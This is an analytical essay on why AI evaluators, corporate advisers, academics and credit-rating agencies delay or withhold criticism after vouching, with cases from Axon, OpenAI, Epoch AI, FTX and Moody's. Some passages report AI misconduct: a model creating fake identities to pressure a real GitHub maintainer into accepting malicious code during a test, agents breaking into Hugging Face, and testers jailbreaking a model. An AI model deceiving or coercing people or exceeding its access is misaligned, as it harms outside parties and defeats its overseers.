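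Ministers have their own reasons to want good relations with AI developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but thinks its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which will be easier if developers cooperate. People also move between government and the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's case does not involve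 the institute directly, but its staff can see that a developer they test may later employ them.

The institute refuses to call any system safe, which protects it from one source of pressure. When it began in November 2023, it announced that its evaluations would not aim to declare systems safe, since existing techniques might not justify that verdict. It therefore has less to retract when it discovers a flaw. But the public may still take news that the government has tested a model as approval, and Elmore's answer encourages that impression. The institute then lends credibility without making any statement that it could later correct.

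Much of what it finds never reaches the public in detail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. That is valuable if the developers fix them, but the public can't learn from a total which company was responsible, how serious the flaws were, or whether any remain.

The institute's public warnings tend to be about AI in general. On 30 November it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the same day that the institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This is a serious public warning from a government body, but it carried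 little risk for the institute because it applies to every developer equally and supported the prime minister's own call for global action.

Findings about a named partner are more informative. In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat such safeguards). They also noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, which made the finding less damaging. The tests show that the institutes were willing to embarrass a partner, but because this was a first verdict, they don't show whether the institutes would correct themselves.

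A 2026 case was awkward for both the institute and its partner. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny attributes this account to Anthropic and reports that the institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A tester has an extra reason to keep quiet when a test goes wrong like this, because people will ask why the test could affect someone outside it. In this case, silence was pointless because the developer could also disclose what happened.

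The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation faces a similar tension, because it has to find fault with American models and also defend the companies that make them. When the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name in June 2025, the department made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It also told the centre to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

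In September 2025 the centre published a harsh evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that they performed worse and were less secure than American models, and that AI agents built on them were far more likely to obey malicious instructions. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre had no access to lose, and its criticism pleased the ministers it answers to. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence of how the centre would treat an American partner. Ruberry reports growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework, and that lack makes the centre's treatment of American partners harder to assess.

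### Looking for silence that worked

None of these episodes shows an AI evaluator or institute hiding a problem with something it had endorsed. But outsiders would see the same thing whether validators were honest or good at hiding problems, because a problem that stays hidden leads to no report, correction or scandal. More examples of candour don't settle which is true, because ten published problems could be all that an evaluator found or a tenth of them.

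Researchers could estimate how many problems an evaluator hides if some problems also came to light in another way. Suppose leaked documents reveal 20 serious problems that an evaluator knew about, 14 of which it had already published. If leaks are equally likely for published and hidden problems, the evaluator publishes about 70% of what it finds. If it has published 35 problems in total, it probably knew of about 50 and hid 15. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

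The numbers are invented, and the assumption about leaks could easily be wrong. Employees may be more eager to leak a problem because the evaluator has hidden it. If hidden problems are twice as likely to leak as published ones, the evaluator has hidden only 7 or 8 and publishes about 82%. But fewer people may know about a hidden problem. If that makes it half as likely to leak, the evaluator has hidden 30 and publishes only 54%. Far too few problems have leaked from AI evaluations for even this rough calculation, and employees who fear for their jobs will not leak many more.

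A later incident can also reveal that an evaluator kept quiet about a problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could ask what anyone who had recently tested the company's models had known. Nothing suggests that METR had seen the break-in coming when it published its June evaluation. An incident proves only that a problem existed, and most evaluators who tested a model that later misbehaves will have missed the problem. Investigators would need dated notes or messages to tell whether an evaluator missed it or hid it.

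Absences are easier to look for. A company may drop out of a regular assessment, an evaluator may stop reviewing a developer it used to review every few months, or a new model may appear without the usual outside test. Anthropic's refusal in September left such a gap in the British institute's work. The explanation is often innocent, such as a lack of staff or a changed release date. But outsiders can notice an absence only if they know what should have been there, so evaluators that publish their plans in advance make their own silence easier to detect. If METR had announced the computing-power check before it began, Anthropic could not have dropped it unnoticed, whatever METR chose to disclose.

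Differences between private and public reports are the best trace of the four, because they show what somebody knew at the time. The August risk report is an example, though in that case the developer told the public less and the evaluator revealed it. To catch an evaluator doing the same, someone else would have to compare what it told the developer with what it told the public. METR wrote a private report for each company in its industry pilot, and the British institute's findings on unreleased models must also exist in a fuller form than a total in dozens. A parliamentary committee with confidential access to such documents could report whether the two versions agreed without publishing any secrets.

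## Why advisers, academic partners and moral authorities resign or stay quiet

Companies expect their advisers to say more in private than in public, whereas an evaluator that did the same would need to explain why. A company shows its advisers plans it hasn't announced and listens to their objections, which they keep private. It may stop sharing plans with an adviser who takes a disagreement to the newspapers. Professional evaluators usually have contracts that state what they may publish, but an adviser may have only an informal understanding, and may feel obliged to resign before criticising the company in public.

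### The argument from influence

The usual defence of this bargain is that advisers do more good inside than outside. In an invented example, an adviser expects to serve for another five years. The company makes four important decisions a year and the adviser improves one in ten of them, so by staying, the adviser can expect to improve two. The company then plans something the adviser thinks is wrong, and a public resignation would have a 50% chance of stopping it. Resigning does more good only if stopping the plan would do more good than improving four of the other decisions.

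Advisers can reasonably argue for staying and objecting in private. If they publicised every disagreement, companies would stop consulting them. A company can also give way more easily to a private objection, because it doesn't have to back down in public. An adviser who resigns no longer sees the company's later plans, and the replacement may be less critical or less competent. An adviser can resign only once, so it makes sense to save that step for something important.

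But the sum leaves out what the company gains from the adviser's name. Suppose the name also helps the company get a harmful decision past its critics about three times in ten years. Over five years, that cancels one and a half of the two improvements, so the adviser should resign over any plan that matters more than one ordinary decision. Advisers can easily overlook this harm, since they see the changes they win in meetings but not the critics who stay quiet because a respected person is on the board.

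Concessions can mislead an adviser too. A company might grant nine requests, each worth 1 to the public, and refuse a tenth worth 20. The adviser has won 90% of the arguments but only 31% of the total value. Each small victory makes staying seem effective and gives the adviser more to lose by leaving. This can happen even if the company isn't cynical, because it will agree most readily to requests that require it to give up the least.

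James Thomson, a former White House aide, described a similar problem, the "effectiveness trap", in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials who doubted the war kept quiet so that their colleagues would still listen to them on a later, more important question. Such officials may never find a question important enough to speak up about, because there is always another one after it.

The example suggests how advisers can check whether they are in the trap. With five years left, they should resign only over a plan worth more than four ordinary decisions. With one year left, staying is worth 0.4 of an improved decision, and the threshold falls to 0.8 of an ordinary decision. An adviser who is no more willing to resign in the last year than in the first is probably staying for some other reason, such as the status of the job or a wish to justify having taken it.

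Advisers who would never leave may have less influence than they think. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. A company that expects its advisers to stay no matter what can refuse their more demanding requests.

### A board that resigned

The AI ethics board of Axon, the company that makes the Taser stun gun, achieved a good deal through patience. Nine resigning members listed its successes in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data, and promoted legislation to control licence-plate readers. When the board insisted that Axon should treat communities, rather than the police, as its real customers, the company set up a coalition of community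 leaders to comment on its products.

The members could also tell the public and legislators what Axon was considering, which made the bargain less restrictive than most. In the spring of 2022, they voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would have used Taser-armed drones only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it insisted on the controls that a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report about the proposal and its own deliberations. The members had found a way to disagree in public without leaving, and none of this led to a mass resignation.

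On 2 June, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places. Constant AI-powered surveillance, which the board had warned against for years, would trigger the drones. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Four days after the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned.

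Only eight members had opposed the small trial, so at least one of the nine who left must have voted for it. That person could accept a cautious experiment with armed drones but not a company that bypassed its own board. By then, members could no longer justify staying by pointing to their influence, because Axon had shown that it would ignore them on exactly the kind of question they had been saving it for.

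*Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported that Axon halted the project on the day the nine board members resigned. Resigning together probably helped, because a company can attribute one departure to a personal quarrel but can't easily do that when three-quarters of a board leave with a joint explanation. The other three members did not sign the statement. They may have disagreed with it, or thought that somebody should stay to see whether Axon revived the plan.

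The nine had stopped one product but given up their say over the rest, consistent with the argument from influence. The Markup reported the following year that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The nine could still criticise the purchase, but they no longer had a right to hear about such plans early. However, they probably wouldn't have had much say if they had stayed, given how Axon had treated them in June.

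### Boards that companies closed

An adviser who leaves before gaining any influence gives up much less than one who leaves afterward. In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to its post *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google encouraged members to share general lessons and planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that the council would have met four times that year.

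Within a week one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he was leaving because he didn't think the council was the "right forum" for such questions, according to Mobile World Live. Google employees published an open letter demanding the removal of another, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Fortune (2019). Some commentators also objected to a member from a drone company with links to the US military. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said the council couldn't function as it had wanted, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*.

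Acquisti had won no concessions that he would need to protect. No one on the council had discovered a hidden problem at Google, and the dispute was mostly about who the council's members were. Google and Axon both backed down within days of a public protest, but at Google the pressure came largely from employees, who are harder to replace than a panel of advisers.

A company can also close a board that is working well. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, appointed a panel of unpaid public figures to review its health work with British hospitals. The panel had a budget to commission its own investigations and published a report every year. In 2018 it urged DeepMind Health to make its separation from its parent company, Alphabet, more secure, so that its promises would last. That November Google announced that it would take over the team that made DeepMind's app for hospitals,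 and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel had suited a British organisation but was unlikely to suit a global one.

The annual report had let the reviewers publish their concern without resigning or leaking anything. But they had no power to keep the panel going, so they lost their inside access just when the change they had worried about took place. Their earlier reports remained available to anyone who wanted reassurance about DeepMind's health work, though the panel would no longer update them.

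### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's council of well-being experts, introduced on 14 October 2025, has been quieter. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) leaves decisions with the company: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement mentions no right for members to publish their advice, but it does give examples of their influence. Before the council formally existed, some of them had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

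A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of what followed. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members objected unanimously, though the company had already told them it intended to go ahead. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

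The members had reason to worry about minors. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them.

The public did not know about the council's objection when OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) on 27 February. The company wrote that it was working closely with experts from the council on a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. That may well have been accurate, but a parent who read it would probably have assumed that the council was broadly content with OpenAI's approach to mental health. In fact, all the council's members had recently opposed one of the company's most controversial plans.

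OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, and the *Journal* revealed the objection later that month. By 26 March the company had shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

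For about two months, then, the council's members knew something the public didn't, and it would have weakened the reassurance their names gave. This comes close to silence after vouching. In their defence, Altman had announced the plan publicly, so anyone could object to it, and OpenAI had not yet launched anything that could hurt users. The members may also have promised confidentiality, and it could have been one of them who eventually talked to the *Journal*. Still, it would have been useful for parents and regulators to know, while the company was still deciding, that OpenAI's chosen experts were unanimous.

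The members' private objection may have worked. OpenAI postponed the feature before the newspaper reported their views, so public embarrassment over the council can't have been the only cause. But the company had other reasons to stop. Its engineers had trouble training models to produce erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, some employees thought the feature didn't fit OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to its reputation. According to The Next Web, the investors' objection may have been decisive. A council member could reasonably take some credit and decide that staying had been right, and no outsider could show that this was wrong.

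In April, after the dispute became public, a document from the EU website Better Internet for Kids (2026) still described the council as guiding OpenAI's work. Advisers can keep giving a company credibility with people who haven't heard about a dispute.

OpenAI originally named eight members. A June 2026 version of its announcement lists six, omitting Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski without explanation. They may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, and nothing connects their absence to the dispute. But if an adviser left in protest and said nothing, outsiders would see only that a name was missing from the web page.

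| Board | What members could publish | What set off the break | Who spoke in public | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | Their views on products under consideration | A plan announced without the required consultation | Nine of twelve members | Halted the plan, but later bought a drone maker |
| Google | General lessons from their work | A dispute over the choice of members | One member, and many employees | Closed the council |
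| DeepMind Health | An annual report | Google's takeover of the team | The panel, before the takeover | Closed the panel |
| OpenAI | Nothing specified in the announcement | A plan for erotic chats, though no open break followed | No member by name | Postponed the feature indefinitely |

Members of the Axon and DeepMind Health boards could criticise the companies as part of their normal work, so they didn't have to choose between silence and resignation. An adviser who publishes a mild disagreement every year also has less to explain when publishing a serious one. Four boards are too few to prove that the right to publish prevents silence or resignation, especially since boards that never disagree in public rarely attract attention.

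### Academics who needed Meta's data

Academics have less reason than advisers to accept private influence as a reward, because their careers depend on publishing. But a company can still restrain them by controlling the data. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin, spent 2020 to 2023 observing a partnership in which outside academics and Meta researchers studied how Facebook and Instagram had affected the 2020 US election. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted dozens of interviews, and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents.

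In *Independence by Permission* (*Science*, 2023), Wagner found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that future partnerships shouldn't copy the arrangement. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Hendrix asked him how both could be true.

The outside academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta could still refuse anything that might endanger users' privacy or break the law. It also rejected proposals to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, so the academics could only study changes such as switching Facebook off or showing posts in chronological order. They never had the raw data on their own computers, but they checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen while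 Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

This arrangement made it hard for the academics to know what they were missing. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta turned down academics who asked for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted their paper, one of them said it was a pity they had not had such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. Another team on the project turned out to be working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

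Academics in this position can stay silent about a problem without deciding to, because the company never tells them about it. To avoid this, they would need a right to see the data, or at least a list of what data exists.

Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. The project had 17 planned papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. The recommended order had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them, and the academics agreed to it. But one of the delayed papers was a broad account of how information spreads on Facebook, and its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it to get tenure. Someone in that position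 has a strong personal reason to stay on good terms with the company that holds the data.

The academics spoke up when Meta exaggerated their findings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do little to cause harmful polarisation. Meta wanted to release his statement before the papers came out, but delayed it after Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, who led the outside team, objected strongly. Once it appeared, some of the academics publicly disagreed with it, as Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* describes. *Science* also objected, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

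The researchers took a risk, because at least 13 unfinished papers still depended on Meta's cooperation. But they were defending their findings, so they had no earlier judgement to take back. They had also prepared for a dispute by refusing Meta's money and hiring their own public relations team. Wagner points out that researchers at poorer universities, or in poorer countries, often couldn't afford to do this.

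In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta introduced Wagner as the independent observer and quoted his summary of the experiments, including the finding that the changes to people's feeds did not reduce polarisation. Meta also claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", although Wagner's central point was that their independence had depended on Meta's permission. He had published his praise and criticism together, but the company could still use the praise without the criticism.

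### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, got into more trouble than Meta's partners because it was late to disclose that OpenAI had supported its FrontierMath benchmark. It released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, when earlier models had managed less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until then.

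A contractor on the project complained about this in January in a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions.

Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the questions and answers for all but a set of 50. Epoch AI was still completing that set, and OpenAI would get only its questions.

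Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, replied to the contractor that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on the problems. Several readers thought this didn't address the main concern. A company that can test its models on a benchmark as often as it likes can try many versions and keep whatever raises the score, without training on the questions. Rivals without access can't do the same. None of this shows that o3's score was false. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said the group couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

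Besiroglu apologised and partly blamed the contract, which had barred Epoch AI from revealing who paid and what OpenAI could see. Epoch AI later said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and had asked for it before the November launch. But it acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and had told only some of them.

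The contract also doesn't explain all that happened after 20 December. Epoch AI had permission to announce the partnership by then, but it didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the answers. Those facts mattered more than the funding because they affected how much readers should trust the 25% result. Epoch AI disclosed them only after the contractor's post. An earlier correction would have drawn attention to what the first statement left out.

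A small group that wanted to build an expensive test understandably accepted a willing sponsor. Besiroglu himself accepted that openness with the mathematicians should have been a condition of the deal, and Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and access to data from the outset in future. It also showed some independence in April 2025, when it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, an awkward result for the company that had paid for the test. OpenAI's figure from the previous December came from a different version of the model with more computing power, so the two results don't contradict each other.

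### The Rome Call and approval without an end date

Moral authorities rarely publish test scores that they might later need to correct. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign it. Signatories commit to six principles, including transparency, inclusion and responsibility. Cisco joined in 2024, and Jewish, Muslim and other religious leaders have also signed.

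The Vatican endorsed the principles and the companies promised to follow them, but the Vatican never certified that any company was doing so. Still, when an archbishop and a company president sign the same document at a public ceremony, many people will assume the Church thinks well of the company. The text of the Call includes no way to check whether signatories keep their promise and no procedure for removing those that break it.

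This makes it awkward to express disapproval. Suppose a company that had signed released a system that plainly broke the principle of transparency. Church leaders could criticise the industry in general, but the public would learn nothing about the company from that. To remove the company's name, they would first have to decide who had the authority, what counted as a breach, and whether the company deserved a chance to reply. The company would ask why they had singled it out. Without agreed rules, even a fair removal could look like a political attack, so it would be easier to leave the name in place.

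Religious leaders have a better argument than most advisers for staying in touch with an AI developer. They generally believe in talking to people whose conduct they disapprove of, and a church that dealt only with blameless companies would have little influence on the industry. But they can talk to a company without appearing beside it at a signing. If they want to persuade the company, a private meeting may do as much good and gives it less to advertise.

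### Sam Bankman-Fried's friends

The harm a moral endorsement can do is clearer in a case from outside AI development. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a lot of money and give it away.

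In 2018 a group of senior employees left Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, after a dispute over how he ran it. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned effective altruism leaders, including MacAskill, that he was untrustworthy. MacAskill nevertheless became an adviser to the FTX Future Fund, which started in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. In March 2022 he texted Elon Musk to suggest that Musk and Bankman-Fried might buy Twitter together. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

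FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that Alameda had been using FTX customers' money. MacAskill and the fund's staff resigned publicly the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, saying they doubted that the business was honest. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

MacAskill said in 2024 that he had known about the split at Alameda but had not suspected fraud. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, hired a law firm to investigate, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the crimes. The warnings had come from people who had lost a business dispute, and the firm they warned about then prospered. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud.

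These replies are a good answer to the accusation that the movement's leaders hid a crime, but a weaker answer to the question of whether MacAskill should still have been vouching for Bankman-Fried in 2022. MacAskill had vouched for Bankman-Fried's character, which was what the warnings were about, so "very much so" was too strong even if the warnings didn't reveal a fraud.

MacAskill and his colleagues had to consider more than their own reputations. Breaking with Bankman-Fried would have cost good causes a lot of money, which can make silence feel unselfish. Suppose a leader of the movement had thought there was only a 5% chance that the warnings pointed to a disaster, and expected a public break to cost charities $100 million. If a break was certain to prevent the disaster, speaking up would have been worthwhile for any disaster costing more than $2 billion. FTX's customers were missing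 about $8 billion. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, and a philosopher's public doubts might not have stopped anything. But the example shows how someone who considers only the likely outcome and the grants that would certainly be lost can make a serious mistake without being greedy.

MacAskill also had options short of a public break. He could have told Musk that he admired Bankman-Fried's giving but couldn't vouch for how he did business, or simply not made the introduction. Neither would have required him to prove an accusation or take back anything he had said. An adviser or religious leader who has begun to doubt an AI developer can likewise refuse the next quotation or joint appearance. Refusing doesn't correct what people already believe, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it stops the endorsement from growing while the doubts remain.

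## Why credit-rating agencies downgrade late

A credit rating stays in force until the agency changes or withdraws it, so an agency can't stop vouching for a borrower just by staying silent, as MacAskill could have with Bankman-Fried. Researchers can also check ratings against what happens, since every borrower eventually repays or defaults. Their work shows that agencies often downgrade late, though the evidence on why is less clear.

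### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest agencies, runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to D for default. *Avoiding the rating bounce* (Löffler, 2002) reports that, historically, about 0.9% of borrowers rated BB defaulted within a year, compared with about 22% of those rated CCC. Ratings of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Many large investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so they have to sell when a borrower drops below that line.

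After an agency issues a rating, its analysts keep following the borrower's finances, and a committee votes on any change. Between changes, the agency can publish an outlook on where the rating may be heading, or put the borrower on a watchlist while it looks into a recent event.

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. The large ones now use an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the issuer of a security pays for its rating. Moody's, S&P and Fitch have all worked this way since the 1970s, according to *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022). These three issue about 98% of all ratings, by one estimate in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011). The same report compares issuer-pays to a home seller hiring the appraiser on the buyer's behalf.

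### Fees from the borrower

An agency that downgrades a client risks losing its fees, which are part of A in the decision rule. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested whether this risk delays downgrades by studying loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. One of these loans, to the Walt Disney Company in 2005, was for up to $2.25 billion. If S&P had cut Disney from A+ to A, the interest rate would have stayed the same, but a further cut to A- would have cost Disney up to about $225,000 a year.

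When this extra cost was one standard deviation larger, agencies were 0.67 percentage points (26%) less likely to downgrade the borrower in a given quarter. If they looked only at the risk of default, the size of the cost shouldn't affect their decisions. They also took longer to make costly downgrades, and were more reluctant to make them when the client was a profitable one.

A company that expects to do well may be more willing to accept a loan that costs more after a downgrade, which could produce the same pattern without favouritism. Herpfer and Maturana therefore compared the same loan at different times, since the cost of the next downgrade depends on the borrower's current grade. They also looked at companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which could hardly hide their trouble from the agencies, and still found the effect. The effect didn't weaken after S&P and Moody's reached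 settlements with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings and renewed their commitment to quality.

Other studies of fees look at how high ratings are more than at how late they change. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) found that companies with a longer relationship with their agency had higher ratings on average but didn't default any less often. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014) that Moody's became more generous to issuers, relative to S&P, after it sold shares to the public.

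Another way to isolate the effect of fees is to compare the big three with an agency that investors pay. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, did this with Egan-Jones, testing whether one agency's rating changes helped to predict another's. Research on the years up to 2002 had found that Egan-Jones led and the others followed. Berwart and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2007 and found that a downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by the big agencies more likely for up to six months, but a downgrade by a big agency also made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four.

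Borrowers paid the big agencies throughout this period, so the issuer-pays model doesn't make a long delay inevitable. Berwart and colleagues think the agencies improved because tighter regulation was threatening their market power. Still, share prices fell further after downgrades by Egan-Jones than after downgrades by the big agencies, which suggests that investors found Egan-Jones's more informative.

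Egan-Jones was also unusual because, until December 2007, it lacked the official status that allows regulators to rely on an agency's ratings, so it could change a rating with less disruption. But Berwart and colleagues describe later research which found that it was still quicker than Moody's after gaining this status, which strengthens the case that payment matters.

### Waiting until a downgrade looks permanent

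Agencies may also delay as a matter of policy. Moody's says it changes a rating only when it is unlikely to reverse the change soon afterwards, because investors want stable ratings. If a fund has to sell a bond after a downgrade and buys it back after an upgrade three months later, it pays to trade twice and may lose money on the price.

Löffler simulated how much delay this policy could cause. In his model, a borrower's financial health moves up or down at random each month. Just after it crosses the line between two grades, it is about as likely to cross back as not. An agency that wants to avoid reversals must therefore wait until the borrower is well past the line. If the agency accepts no more than a 20% chance of a reversal within a year, the borrower has to fall about 93% of the way through the next grade before the agency downgrades it.

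Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories for each version of the policy, starting with a BB borrower that had a 0.94% chance of defaulting within a year. The table shows the borrower's typical default risk just before its first downgrade.

| Agency's policy | Median risk of default within a year, just before the downgrade |
|---|---|
| Check monthly and act at once | 1.04% |
| Check twice a year and act at once | 1.16% |
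| Check monthly, but accept at most a 20% chance of reversal within six months | 1.30% |
| Check monthly, but accept at most a 10% chance of reversal within a year | 2.41% |

So an agency that checked only twice a year but acted on what it saw would warn investors sooner than one that checked every month but followed either of the cautious policies.

The simulation also reproduces a pattern in real ratings. In one study of bonds issued between 1970 and 1985, two successive rating changes in the same direction were, on average, about 1.75 times as common as two in opposite directions. Löffler's model gives a ratio of 1.71 with the six-month policy in the table, but only 0.39 if the agency acts at once and 0.80 if it merely checks twice a year. The policy therefore explains the pattern much better than infrequent checking. Löffler concedes that it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation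 that analysts are slow to absorb new information.

A policy of keeping ratings stable can delay downgrades even without a conflict of interest, but it still lets an agency leave a rating in place after it has stopped believing it. Löffler suggests that agencies tell investors how far a borrower's credit quality can move before they change its rating, so that investors can at least allow for the delay. The policy alone can't explain Herpfer and Maturana's finding that agencies wait longer when a downgrade costs the client more.

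### Old ratings and the mortgage crisis

An agency wins business by rating new debts and has less to gain from reviewing old ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team can examine ten securities a week and receives eight new ones. If it rates the new ones first, it can review only two old ratings a week, so reviewing 1,000 of them would take almost ten years.

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into mortgage bonds, and then bundled pieces of those bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Moody's and S&P gave investment-grade ratings to tens of thousands of these securities. By 2006 both agencies had revised their models to make the ratings more accurate, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that they didn't use the new models to re-evaluate securities they had already rated. Investors kept relying on ratings from the old models.

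According to the investigation, one cause of late downgrades was a lack of resources for checking old ratings. In March 2000, the head of Moody's structured finance group in Paris wrote that she was leaving because she could see no strategy except to maximise market share and profit margins "with insufficient resources". In a 2002 survey, most of the structured finance staff who responded agreed that completing new deals was paramount. But the agencies were earning record revenues by the middle of the decade and could have hired more people, so the shortage was partly their own choice.

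Some of the staff knew that losses threatened the old ratings. In September 2006 an S&P employee wrote in an email that the head of the surveillance group, which monitored existing ratings, was seeing losses in the high 40s to low 50s per cent on some loans. The employee wanted to publish a commentary with the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". This is close to a pure case of silence after vouching, because the data would have undermined ratings that S&P was still asking investors to trust.

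Both agencies had been warning about the mortgage market since 2003. The warnings were general and did not mention any security the agencies had rated, so the agencies could publish them without contradicting their own ratings.

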